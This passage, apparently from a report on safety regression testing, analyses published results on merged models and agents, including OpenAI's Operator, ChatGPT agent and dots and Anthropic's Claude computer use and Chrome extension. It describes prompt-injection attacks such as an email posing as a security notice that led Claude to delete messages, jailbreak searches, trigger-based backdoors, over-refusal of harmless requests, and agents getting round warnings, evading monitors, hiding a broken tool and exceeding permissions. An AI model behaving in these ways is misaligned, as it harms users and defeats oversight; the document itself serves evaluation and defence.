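| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
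| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

The Gemma merge looks the safest on plain requests, but 60 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded against it. The base model was just as weak against them, but a developer who tested only the merge might blame the maths adapter. Qwen2.5-14B is the exception, because its rise from 8 to 14 per cent on plain requests is too large to put down to chance. Even a base with strong refusals can therefore lose some of them in a harmless merge. Its rise on jailbreaks was eight requests out of 50, which could be chance.

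Zhe and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on general instructions, code and maths, then merged the results in pairs. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests was zero for merges built on the two Llama-2 models and close to zero for those built on the other four. The researchers then searched automatically for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. They tuned the text on some merges and tested it on others that had the same base but combined different fine-tuned models. The text succeeded 61 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the base, and much less often on merges with a different base. They conclude that the merges inherit a weakness from their shared base.

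#### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly agree about plain requests. Neither found that harmless merging made a Llama model more compliant, though Zhe and colleagues did not test Mistral, the base model with the clearest loss of safety in Ma and colleagues' study. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 17 per cent of requests before any merge in Ma and colleagues' test, while merges of the similar Llama-3-8B complied with almost none in Zhe and colleagues' test. Most of that gap is probably because the two groups used different sets of requests. A small shift in compliance would not show up on a set of requests that every version refuses.

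The merging method doesn't make much difference either. Zhe and colleagues' attack succeeded 58 to 68 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B merges made by six methods.

Attack strength matters far more. Ma and colleagues call Llama robust because an automated search raised the success rate against its maths merge only from 6 to 12 per cent, and jailbreaks reached 22 to 24 per cent against its maths merges. Zhe and colleagues' attack reached 68 per cent on merges of Llama-3-8B. The models differ, but the gap is more likely to exist because Zhe and colleagues tuned their attack on models closely related to its targets. A merge that withstands one attack may therefore fail against another, so calling a merge robust means little unless the developer says which attacks were tried and with how much effort.

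Both studies also trace much of the weakness to the base model. It remains unsettled whether merging makes an inherited weakness worse. Zhe and colleagues' attack succeeded about 38 per cent of the time on unmerged fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models and 66 per cent on merged ones, and the other five base models showed similar gaps. They take this as a sign that merging contributes, but they had tuned the attack on merged models, so it would naturally work better on those. A fair comparison would require the same effort on an attack against the unmerged models.

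Their evidence that the weakness dates from pretraining is also indirect. The "pretrained" models they started from were chat versions that had already been through safety training, so the merged models may have inherited a flaw from that training instead.

On balance, the conflict is small. A harmless merge into a base with strong refusals often leaves plain refusals intact, and most of the merged model's vulnerability to stronger attacks was already present in the base. A developer can distinguish the vulnerability that the merge added from what the base already had by running the same attacks on both models. However, a merged model that fails 60 per cent of the time may be unfit for release even if its base was no better.

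#### How much cancellation explains

Ma and colleagues also measured how much each task vector overlapped with the directions in the weights that change when someone removes refusals. Task vectors for maths, code, medicine, finance and law overlapped by about 0.1 per cent. The uncensored model's overlapped by 99 per cent, partly because the researchers defined those directions using a model made by the same recipe.

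In the two-weight example, such a small overlap would mean almost no loss of safety, but real models can lose much more. A second uncensored model also had an overlap of 0.1 per cent, and merging it into Qwen raised the attack success rate from 20 to 47 per cent. An Alpaca adapter with 3 per cent overlap raised it to 28 per cent. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports a similar result from merging two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to classify harmful prompts and one to refuse them. The merged models lost abilities unevenly even though the two updates did not point in opposite directions. Cancellation is therefore only one way to lose safe behaviour, so a developer can't rule out a loss by checking the weights for cancellation.

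### Repairs and what they cost

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repair only the layers that seem to have drifted from safe behaviour. In addition to the skill adapter, they train a safety adapter on safe replies to harmful prompts. For each layer, they estimate a safety direction by subtracting the model's weights before post-training from its released weights, then measure how closely the skill adapter's update follows that direction. If the match falls below a threshold, they replace the update with a weighted average of the two adapters' updates.

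They tested this on four models with adapters trained on school maths problems. The table shows what percentage of replies to one set of harmful requests a judge model rated unsafe, followed by the percentage of maths problems answered correctly.

| Model | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: maths adapter | Unsafe: repaired | Maths: original | Maths: adapter | Maths: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
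| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

The repair barely reduced maths performance, and three of the models became safer than the originals. But a developer needs the extra safety adapter, the weights from before post-training and a suitable threshold. The main results also don't include refusals of harmless requests.

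Without repair, a maths adapter more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe replies in this experiment. Ma and colleagues' maths adapter reduced them in the same model, even at full scale, where the merge is the same as the model with its adapter. The two groups used different requests and judges, and may have trained their adapters differently. A developer can therefore infer very little about the likely effect on safety from knowing only that someone has added a maths adapter.

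Ma and colleagues tried a simplified version of SafeMERGE, which deletes the updates in suspect layers instead of blending them. It cut the uncensored Qwen merge's attack success rate on plain requests from 46 to about 17 per cent, slightly below the base model's rate. Under jailbreaks the rate was still 74 per cent, about the same as the base's 76. Their own repair, which removes the part of a task vector that overlaps with the refusal directions, gave similar results, but it lowered the second uncensored model's rate only from 47 to 45 per cent. Both methods can undo some of the damage from a merge, but neither fixes a weakness the base already had.

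Another option is to keep safety separate from the weights that people modify. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tests two small networks that read a model's internal states without changing them. One classifies the user's request, and the other adjusts the answer if the request is classified as unsafe. The study compares these adapters with ordinary safety training on Zephyr-7B, a model with no explicit safety training. StrongREJECT measures how harmful the answers are, from 0 to 1.

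| Version of Zephyr-7B | StrongREJECT | Safe on JailbreakBench (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) | Knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 46.0 |
| Separate adapters, smaller | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.7 |
| Separate adapters, larger | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.2 |

The smaller version of the safety adapter added less than 2 per cent to the computation and the larger less than 8 per cent. Both preserved more of the model's ability than ordinary safety training did, but they depend on the classifier detecting unsafe requests and on the internal states they were trained on. A new skill adapter or merge changes those states, so the developer would have to retest the safety adapters even though their weights had not changed.

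Safety training after a merge is the most familiar repair. Judging by the Zephyr figures, it might lower the conversation score by about a tenth and the knowledge test score by about 5 points. It may also bring back over-refusal, as it did in the Llama-2 vision experiment. Mixing safety examples into the original fine-tuning data is simpler but can still leave the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful replies fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent at best, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

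### Why passing alone is not enough

Two adapters that each pass a safety test may fail it when combined. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is at least 1.0, and a particular harmful request scores 1.5. If two adapters each lower the score by 0.3, then with either one the score is 1.2 and the model still refuses, but with both the score is 0.9 and the model complies. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately build models that are safe separately but unsafe once merged.

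Each of k adapters can be present or absent, so a developer has 2ᵏ − 1 sets to test, excluding the one with no adapters. Ten adapters give 1,023 sets. Running 1,500 test cases on each set, roughly the number needed to measure a change to within 1 percentage point, produces about 1.5 million replies. If each adapter can also run at any of five scales, ten adapters give more than 60 million settings.

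Most products need only a few combinations of adapters, so a developer can test the ones it plans to offer and prevent users from switching on any others. Testing all 45 pairs of ten adapters would take about 67,500 replies and catch many bad interactions, but not those that occur only when three or more adapters are combined.

Training can also reduce interactions between adapters. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that each relax refusals for authorised users in one subject area. During training, each adapter learns to reproduce the original model's internal states in every other area, so it has little effect there. Developers can then add the adapters together without training one for every combination. This makes bad interactions less likely, but developers can only tell whether it has worked by testing the combined model.

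### Who can test a third party's merge

The base model's developer can test the base and publish the test suite and results, but usually never sees the merge. An adapter's maker can test the adapter on its intended base, but doesn't know what others will combine it with. The person who makes the merge is the first to have the finished weights and the chosen scales, so they are best placed to test the combination before release. A company that puts the merge into a product then has to test it again with its own harness, because nobody upstream has seen that harness.

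A developer who merges adapters needs reliable information from the other developers. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checks whether each public adapter names exactly the right base model. Two of four candidates for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 had been made for earlier versions. The check takes little effort, but an adapter can name the right base and still be unsafe. Problems are harder to trace after the merge because combining adapters obscures which one a behaviour came from (*Compress then Merge*, 2026). A developer who keeps the separate adapters and their individual test results can remove adapters one at a time and rerun the suite.

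Websites that host models could run a standard test suite on popular merges, which would help small teams that can't afford their own tests. The suite would be less useful against deliberate sabotage, which can stay hidden until a request includes a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 per cent when the requests included the trigger.

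Regression testing is simpler when a company fine-tunes its model for customers and keeps the weights on its own servers. It can run its full regression suite on every customer's version before deploying it, and compare the results with the original model's. When the weights are downloadable, the original developer has no such chance to test each version before it is used. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that the versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model were consistently less safe than the models it started from. DeepSeek could have made that comparison before release, because it had both sets of weights.

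## OpenAI's tests when released models gained new tools

Researchers can show what may go wrong by attaching tools to a downloaded model, but only a developer can report what happened to the product people use. OpenAI has published safety results for three agents it built by giving a released model, or a closely related one, tools it had lacked: a new version of Operator in May 2025, ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and dots in September 2026. OpenAI reused many tests from one agent to the next, so readers can see what it retested and what it did not.

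### Operator on o3

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the original Operator, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to use a web browser by looking at the screen and controlling a cursor. Before OpenAI added safeguards, testers gave it 100 tasks like those they expected from users. It made 13 mistakes, and 5 of them were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before any consequential step. In a test on 607 risky tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

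The agent was also more cautious than GPT-4o in ordinary chat. The two avoided unsafe replies equally reliably on OpenAI's standard test, but the agent passed only 55 per cent of the over-refusal cases, which check whether a model answers harmless requests, while GPT-4o passed 90 per cent. OpenAI had tuned the agent to be cautious for its first release.

In May 2025 OpenAI rebuilt Operator on o3, with extra safety training for computer use. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported rerunning the January tests. The new Operator asked for confirmation 94 per cent of the time, up from 92. Prompt injections succeeded 20 per cent of the time, down from 23, and over-refusals of agent tasks fell from 30 to 13 per cent.

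The two small improvements may be due to chance. If OpenAI used the same 607 confirmation tasks, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5, so a large regression is unlikely. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompt injections. With separate samples for the two models, a fall from 23 to 20 per cent would need about 1,400 attacks on each model to be statistically significant.

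For chat, OpenAI compared the new Operator with both the old one and o3 without a browser. Most scores were within a point or two of each other. In one personal-data category, however, o3 gave acceptable answers 100 per cent of the time and the new Operator 92 per cent. The old Operator has no score there because OpenAI had since redefined the category. OpenAI also could not run a newer personal-data test on the old Operator, because its testing software no longer supported that model. Only four months had passed since launch, so a developer that wants to keep using a launch version as a baseline has to keep that version testable.

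One of the published baselines may be wrong. On the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, the addendum lists 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one. But in January, OpenAI had reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for GPT-4o. If the addendum used GPT-4o's score by mistake, the improvement was about half as large as it appears.

OpenAI handled dangerous capabilities differently in the two releases. In January it retested the two capabilities it thought a browser could plausibly affect: helping with biological design work, and acquiring money and computing power without human help. Operator completed 1 per cent of the biology tasks, partly because it misread long DNA sequences on the screen. In May, OpenAI carried over o3's capability ratings to the new Operator after checking that it did worse than o3 on biology tests. One of its reasons was that Operator had no terminal of its own for typing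 commands directly to a computer.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's visual browser with a text browser, a terminal and connectors to services such as Google Drive. It matched or beat o3 on almost all the chat tests for harmful requests and jailbreaks. Its results were less favourable on the tests inherited from Operator. The table shows how often each agent behaved correctly, in per cent.

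| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |

ChatGPT agent did better than the original Operator on four of the five tests, but worse than Operator's o3 version on four. The o3 version is the more relevant baseline because users already had it. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so readers cannot tell which drops are due to chance. The 9-point drop on financial tasks would be statistically significant with 100 cases per model, while the 8-point drop in resistance to fetching and leaking data would need about 250 cases per model.

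These scores are for the model alone. OpenAI also added monitors for prompt injection, restricted the terminal's network access and required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Those safeguards may well have made up for any lost resistance, but OpenAI published no injection scores with them switched on.

The confirmation scores show why a developer should rerun its baseline. In May, OpenAI reported 92 per cent for the original Operator and 94 for the o3 version, but in July it reported 90.8 and 92.1 for the same two models, probably because something in the test or its grading had changed. ChatGPT agent's 91.0 is 3 points below the o3 version's May score but only 1.1 points below its July score. OpenAI took similar care with factual questions by comparing ChatGPT agent with a version of o3 that could also browse, since the browser alone might otherwise have produced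 an apparent improvement.

Some of the tests of ChatGPT agent were new. The agent ignored 99.5 per cent of the injected instructions in a test of its text browser, and it asked for confirmation in at least 99.9 per cent of the most serious cases, such as payments. OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would mistakenly share sensitive data. The agent passed all eight tasks, but eight passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent.

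OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. However, each prompt injection score it published covers only one of the agent's two browsers. OpenAI published no separate scores for injected instructions that arrive through a connector or for those that use the terminal to cause harm.

Adding tools changed OpenAI's view of the biological risk. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level o3 had not reached, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A capability rating for one product may therefore not hold for the next one if it has more tools.

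### Dots and the tests OpenAI reran

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released almost four weeks earlier. A dot handles recurring jobs, contacts its user by text message, email or Slack, and often delegates work to other agents. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the day before the launch OpenAI had said it was holding back a newer model because of its researchers' security concerns.

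OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra system card. It reran old tests, wrote new ones for persistent work, rechecked some safeguards and carried over other results without retesting. The appendix improves on the 2025 cards. Operator and ChatGPT agent had both had further training, so their results mixed the effects of new weights and new tools, whereas with dots OpenAI could run the same model in two harnesses. The appendix also gives the number of runs for most of the new tests, so readers can work out how high the true rate could be when the observed rate is zero.

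To test whether persistence changes behaviour, OpenAI gave Astra a deadline, a tool for checking a simulated clock and a way to wait. The simulated clock allowed OpenAI to test time budgets of up to a year. The table shows failure rates in per cent, and the left column is for Astra at its maximum reasoning budget.

| Test | Maximum reasoning | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
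| Tries to get round a warning | 17.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| Does not disclose a broken search tool | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A longer time budget did not make Astra more likely to try to get round warnings. The rate was slightly lower, but OpenAI cautions that Astra may have tried less hard, since it spent less simulated time on its tasks when it had a year available. The original problem remains, because Astra still tried to get round about one warning in six.

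Astra's failure rate in the broken-search test was about one and a half to two times as high with a time budget as without one. OpenAI points out that every rate is far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8 per cent, but that comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't show whether the extension made Astra worse. A rise from 1.6 to 3.3 per cent would be statistically significant with 1,000 runs per condition but not with 500. Since the rate was higher at all four budgets, OpenAI should probably treat this as a possible regression and repeat the test on new tasks.

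Two other tests produced almost nothing to compare. One checks whether the model tries to bypass Auto-review, a second model that can block commands it judges unsafe, and the other is the hacking exercise with planted systems. A grader flagged one run in each test at the four-hour budget, and OpenAI dismissed both as false positives after reading them. Manual review of flagged runs can only lower the failure count, so it works best alongside a review of some runs that passed.

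A test with a simulated clock shows how the model behaves when given a simulated year, but the model doesn't accumulate a real year's messages, half-finished jobs and changed instructions.

#### Two harnesses and two policies

OpenAI also reran its simulated workplace tests on a harder selection of cases, comparing Astra in the dots harness with Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rate of severe misalignment was 0.84 per cent with dots and slightly higher with Codex. These rates are not comparable with Astra's 3.0 per cent at launch, which counted all misaligned outcomes on a different selection of cases.

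The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness either. OpenAI wrote a special confirmation policy for dots, while Codex used its own default policy, and the dots harness gave the policy higher priority over other instructions. A better policy could therefore have made up for a worse harness. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test all four combinations of policy and harness, with the policy at the same priority in each.

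The difference seems to have mattered in another test, where an agent finds a message board full of improper requests from other agents. At launch, Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never carried out the requests. Dots never engaged with it, and their policy tells them to avoid outside agents unless the user asks otherwise.

Testing the whole package makes sense for the launch decision because that is what users get. The separate effects matter when OpenAI later changes part of the package. If it shortens the confirmation policy because users find it annoying, the 0.84 per cent figure will no longer apply to the product, and the comparison can't be used to estimate how far the rate would rise.

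### New tests for persistent work

An agent that reads incoming mail all day gives attackers many chances to insert instructions. OpenAI tested the dots against such attacks using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red received the dots' confirmation policy and tool descriptions, then wrote emails meant to make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or redirect a payment.

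In the bulk version, each dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. OpenAI counted no successes in 100 runs. In the other version, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a single email, using the dot's earlier replies and tool calls as feedback. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, also without success.

The table lists these results with those from the other new tests for which OpenAI gives counts. Where there were no failures, the last column gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

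| New test | Failures | Failure rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox with 166 attacks | 0 of 100 runs | up to 3% |
| Chain of refined attacks | 0 of 100 chains | up to 3% |
| Misleading hints about what to do next | 0 of 151 tasks | up to 2% |
| User's permission explicitly changes | 0 of 17 episodes | up to 16% |
| Other changes partway through a task | 4 of 32 episodes | 4 to 29% |

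The larger totals are weaker evidence than they look because the attacks weren't independent. If all 16,600 attack emails had been independent, the upper bound would be about 0.02 per cent per email, far below the 3 per cent bounds. But all the emails in a run went to the same dot, and a third of its mail was hostile. After spotting several attacks, it may have treated the rest of its mail with more suspicion, which would be less likely in an ordinary inbox. The refined attacks avoid this problem because OpenAI tried each one on a dot that had not seen the earlier versions. However, each attempt built on the last, so a poor starting attack could make a whole chain of attempts ineffective.

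The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could break GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-Red is therefore a strong attacker, but OpenAI had used its methods to train Astra, so some of Astra's resistance may reflect familiarity with this kind of attack. OpenAI could better test whether the resistance carries over to other attacks by trying Gray Swan's attacks on dots, since some of them worked on Astra at launch, or by using an attacker that played no part in Astra's training.

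Dots did better than Astra's earlier record would predict. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Against Astra at launch, they succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time. At that rate, 2,638 attempts would produce five or six successes. The confirmation policy may have prevented those successes, or the email attacks may have been easier to resist.

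OpenAI doesn't report how often dots held up harmless emails. Each bulk run contained 334 of them, so the test could have measured this too.

#### Human attackers and a revised policy

Internal and external testers tried to take over dots by posing as colleagues, shopping sites and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and attempts to make them send data to outside addresses generally failed. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission, and found that the changes fixed the problems in those scenarios.

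This is a sensible way to find and repair faults, but the retest is weak evidence that the repair works more widely, because OpenAI wrote the new rules with these failures in mind. OpenAI would need new attacks to test the general effect. It would also need to rerun the earlier automated tests if they used the old policy, which is unclear because OpenAI doesn't give the order of the tests.

OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities. It argued that attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually required a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several services. Publishing these reasons improves on the ChatGPT agent card, which withheld the details of its attack testing. The argument about preparation is fairly strong for an attack on one person, but difficulty in reproducing an attack is less reassuring, because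 an attacker can send the same message to thousands of dots and needs it to work on only a few.

#### When permission changes

OpenAI also tested what happens when something changes while a dot is working, such as a user withdrawing permission. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission itself explicitly changed. OpenAI says it was partly ambiguous what the dot could do in the four episodes they failed. More reasoning barely changed the overall result.

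The most worrying figures come from longer sequences of tasks. A dot received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, all in the same environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the new limits from records and context. There were no severe violations, but the share of runs with moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document without authority, rose from 8.6 per cent with five intervening tasks to 19.7 per cent with ten.

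The rate would rise somewhat even if dots were equally careful throughout, since a longer sequence contains more opportunities for error. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6 per cent over seven tasks would mean about 1.3 per cent per task and about 14 per cent over twelve tasks. The observed rate was higher, which suggests that mistakes may become more likely as the history grows, although the difference could be chance if there were few runs. One plausible reason for faster growth is that a dot can carry information from any earlier task into any later one, and twelve tasks contain 66 such pairs, compared with 21 for seven.

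This result gives a better idea of the risks of persistence than the simulated clock, because extra tasks more than doubled the rate of violations while extra time made little difference to most behaviour. Real dots may handle far more than twelve tasks. Even if the violation rate stayed at 1.3 per cent per task, about 54 tasks of this difficulty would give an even chance of at least one violation. A developer could test sequences of 50 or 100 tasks and try clearing the dot's history between unrelated jobs.

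OpenAI notes that the same problem can arise in ordinary Codex sessions with several instructions in a row. But it compared Astra with another model, GPT-6 Sol, in the dots harness, so the comparison doesn't show whether moving Astra from Codex to dots made the violations more common. OpenAI also doesn't name a violation rate that would have stopped the launch. Results for the longer sequences improved with explicit reasoning budgets, so the settings matter too.

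### Safeguards and results carried over

OpenAI adapted Auto-review to dots and tested it again. It took records from dots that its own staff were using and had Astra edit them so that one action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the words that gave permission. It made 30 edited cases in each of six categories. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review would block ordinary work. Measuring both kinds of error is good practice, but 30 cases per category is a small sample. If Auto-review caught 27 of the 30, its true detection rate could be from about 73 to 98 per cent.

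Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, and the dots' failures involved similar ambiguity. Two layers of protection are most useful when they fail in different situations, so OpenAI would learn more by running Auto-review on the actual violations from the long task sequences.

The checks on misuse safeguards came closer to testing the harness directly. The safeguards blocked 92 per cent of attempts at exploit development and attack testing in both dots and Codex. They blocked 87.5 per cent of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85 per cent in Codex. Those last two rates would fit a set of 40 cases, in which they would differ by one case.

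OpenAI also tested whether a 30-minute time budget helped Astra evade monitors for misaligned behaviour, and found that it made little difference. A specialised monitor with access to everything the model wrote and did caught nearly all the attempts. OpenAI's production monitor was less reliable, because the model sometimes avoided triggering the level of alert that summons the security team. Astra could do this before OpenAI put it into dots, so this isn't a regression, but the consequences may be greater for an agent that works while its user is asleep.

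OpenAI did no new tests of biological or cyber capability and carried over Astra's ratings. This is easy to defend for cybersecurity, where Astra already had OpenAI's highest rating, Critical. In biology it was rated High, so a higher rating was still possible. The weights had not changed, but a dot has its own computer, works for longer and can delegate to other agents. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT agent is a reason to check whether such additions matter. The capability section also omits AI self-improvement, another risk OpenAI tracks, where working unattended for long periods could plausibly make a model more capable.

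OpenAI carried over Astra's results from conversation tests on self-harm and emotional reliance, as well as its capability ratings. It did not report rerunning those tests, even though a dot can text its user first and keep in touch for months. A person may come to depend on such an agent in ways that a test of ordinary chat would miss.

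## What Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI report about extensions

Anthropic gave Claude control of a computer in October 2024 and of a web browser in August 2025. By 2026 its system cards included attack rates for each kind of tool. Readers can compare such documents by checking whether the company published a report on the extension, used the earlier version as the baseline, reran its old tests, added new ones, and showed results that had got worse.

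### Claude's computer use in 2024

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could read screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic reran its refusal tests and listed the results beside those of the original version. Refusals of harmful WildChat prompts fell from 96.4 to 89.2 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones fell from 11.0 to 5.3 per cent. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, refusals rose from 1.7 to 4.3 per cent. Anthropic did not comment on the fall in refusals of harmful prompts.

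Chance probably doesn't explain the increase. The published percentages all fit a set of 250 harmful prompts, in which case the original model would have failed to refuse 9 and the upgraded model 27. However many prompts those two groups share, McNemar's test puts the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance below one in 200. The blank-image experiments' measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones fell only from 3.0 to 2.9, so the upgraded model had mostly become more willing to answer both kinds of request. Anthropic had changed much else about the model besides adding computer use, so the new skill may not be the cause.

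The addendum describes the safety work on computer use itself but reports no rates. Testers named four possible abuses, including the mass creation of accounts, and judged none of them imminent. Anthropic trained the model on prompt injections and advised customers to run it on an isolated machine, but did not report how often attacks succeeded. It also decided that its existing tests for catastrophic risks were still adequate, arguing, for example, that computer use gave hackers little that other tools didn't already provide. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that government testers in the US and UK also examined the model before release.

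The brevity was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because the model completed only 14.9 per cent of the tasks in a standard computer-use test, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. But an agent that does most tasks badly can still follow malicious instructions on a web page, so weak performance was a better reason for skipping new tests of catastrophic risk than for leaving out attack rates.

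### The browser extension

Anthropic published attack success rates for its next extension, Claude for Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers and reported 123 test cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. All the tests used autonomous mode, in which Claude takes most actions without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2 per cent afterwards. In one successful attack, Claude followed instructions in an email disguised as a security notice and deleted the user's messages.

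Anthropic used Claude's older computer-use feature as the baseline and says the safeguards brought the browser's attack rate below that feature's. This suggests that the extension would have made Claude easier to attack without them. Anthropic describes the 23.6 per cent figure as a result without safeguards in the text, but as a result with the earlier safeguards in a chart caption. It does not report rerunning refusal or over-refusal tests in the browser.

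Anthropic also tested four attack types that exist only in browsers, such as form fields that people cannot see. The new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero, but Anthropic had designed some of the safeguards for these attacks, which makes the result less impressive. Anthropic does not report the number of attempts, but 35.7 per cent would fit 5 successes out of 14. If there were only 14 attempts, the true success rate with the new safeguards could still be as high as 19 per cent.

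Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". The figure covers only deliberate attacks, so a user's risk also depends on how many hostile pages and emails Claude encounters. Still, one in nine seems far too high for a tool that can read and delete a person's email, and Anthropic itself kept the trial small because of the remaining vulnerabilities.

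A year later, Anthropic released the extension to all paying subscribers and let Claude act without approval for each step, with a classifier checking every action first. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the original evaluation succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic then retired that evaluation because it could no longer measure progress, though it would still have been useful for regression testing.

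The replacement uses stronger attacks written by professional testers. They succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8 per cent against Opus 5. Adding the best safeguards of November 2025 lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 only to 16.7 per cent. With the current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic does not say how often the new classifier blocks a legitimate action.

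The language model that graded the November results was no longer available, so Anthropic sensibly reran Opus 4.5 under the new grading instead of reusing its old score.

### Attack rates by tool in the 2026 cards

The success rate of attacks through one tool can be a poor predictor of the rate through another. VentureBeat pointed out an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time.

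The later Opus cards cover new models rather than extensions, but they show how results for the same tools changed from one release to the next. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the model's reasoning on and the extra safeguards off. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, and the Opus 5 figures come from its July 2026 card. Both cards give the same scores for Opus 4.8, so the tests appear to be the same.

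| Tool | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34 | 7.03 | 0.56 |
| Computer use | 0.46 | 7.14 | 0.54 |
| Browser | 40.0 | 31.5 | 3.70 |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on two of the three tests. Anthropic published the figures but described them generously. It calls the coding result with safeguards a "slight regression", although the attack success rate rose almost fivefold, from 0.43 to 2.09 per cent. It also says in its introduction to these tests that safeguards bring Opus 4.8 into line with Opus 4.7. That is roughly true for coding if the comparison is with Opus 4.7 without safeguards. It is wrong for computer use, where 5.11 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, compared with 0.61 per cent against Opus 4.7.

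Anthropic defends the change as a better balance between resisting attacks and mistaking harmless content for an attack. This may be right, but the card's section on prompt injection has no figures for those mistakes, so readers cannot judge that balance. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also noticed "some backsliding" and thought this was probably because Anthropic had removed some training to avoid dishonesty.

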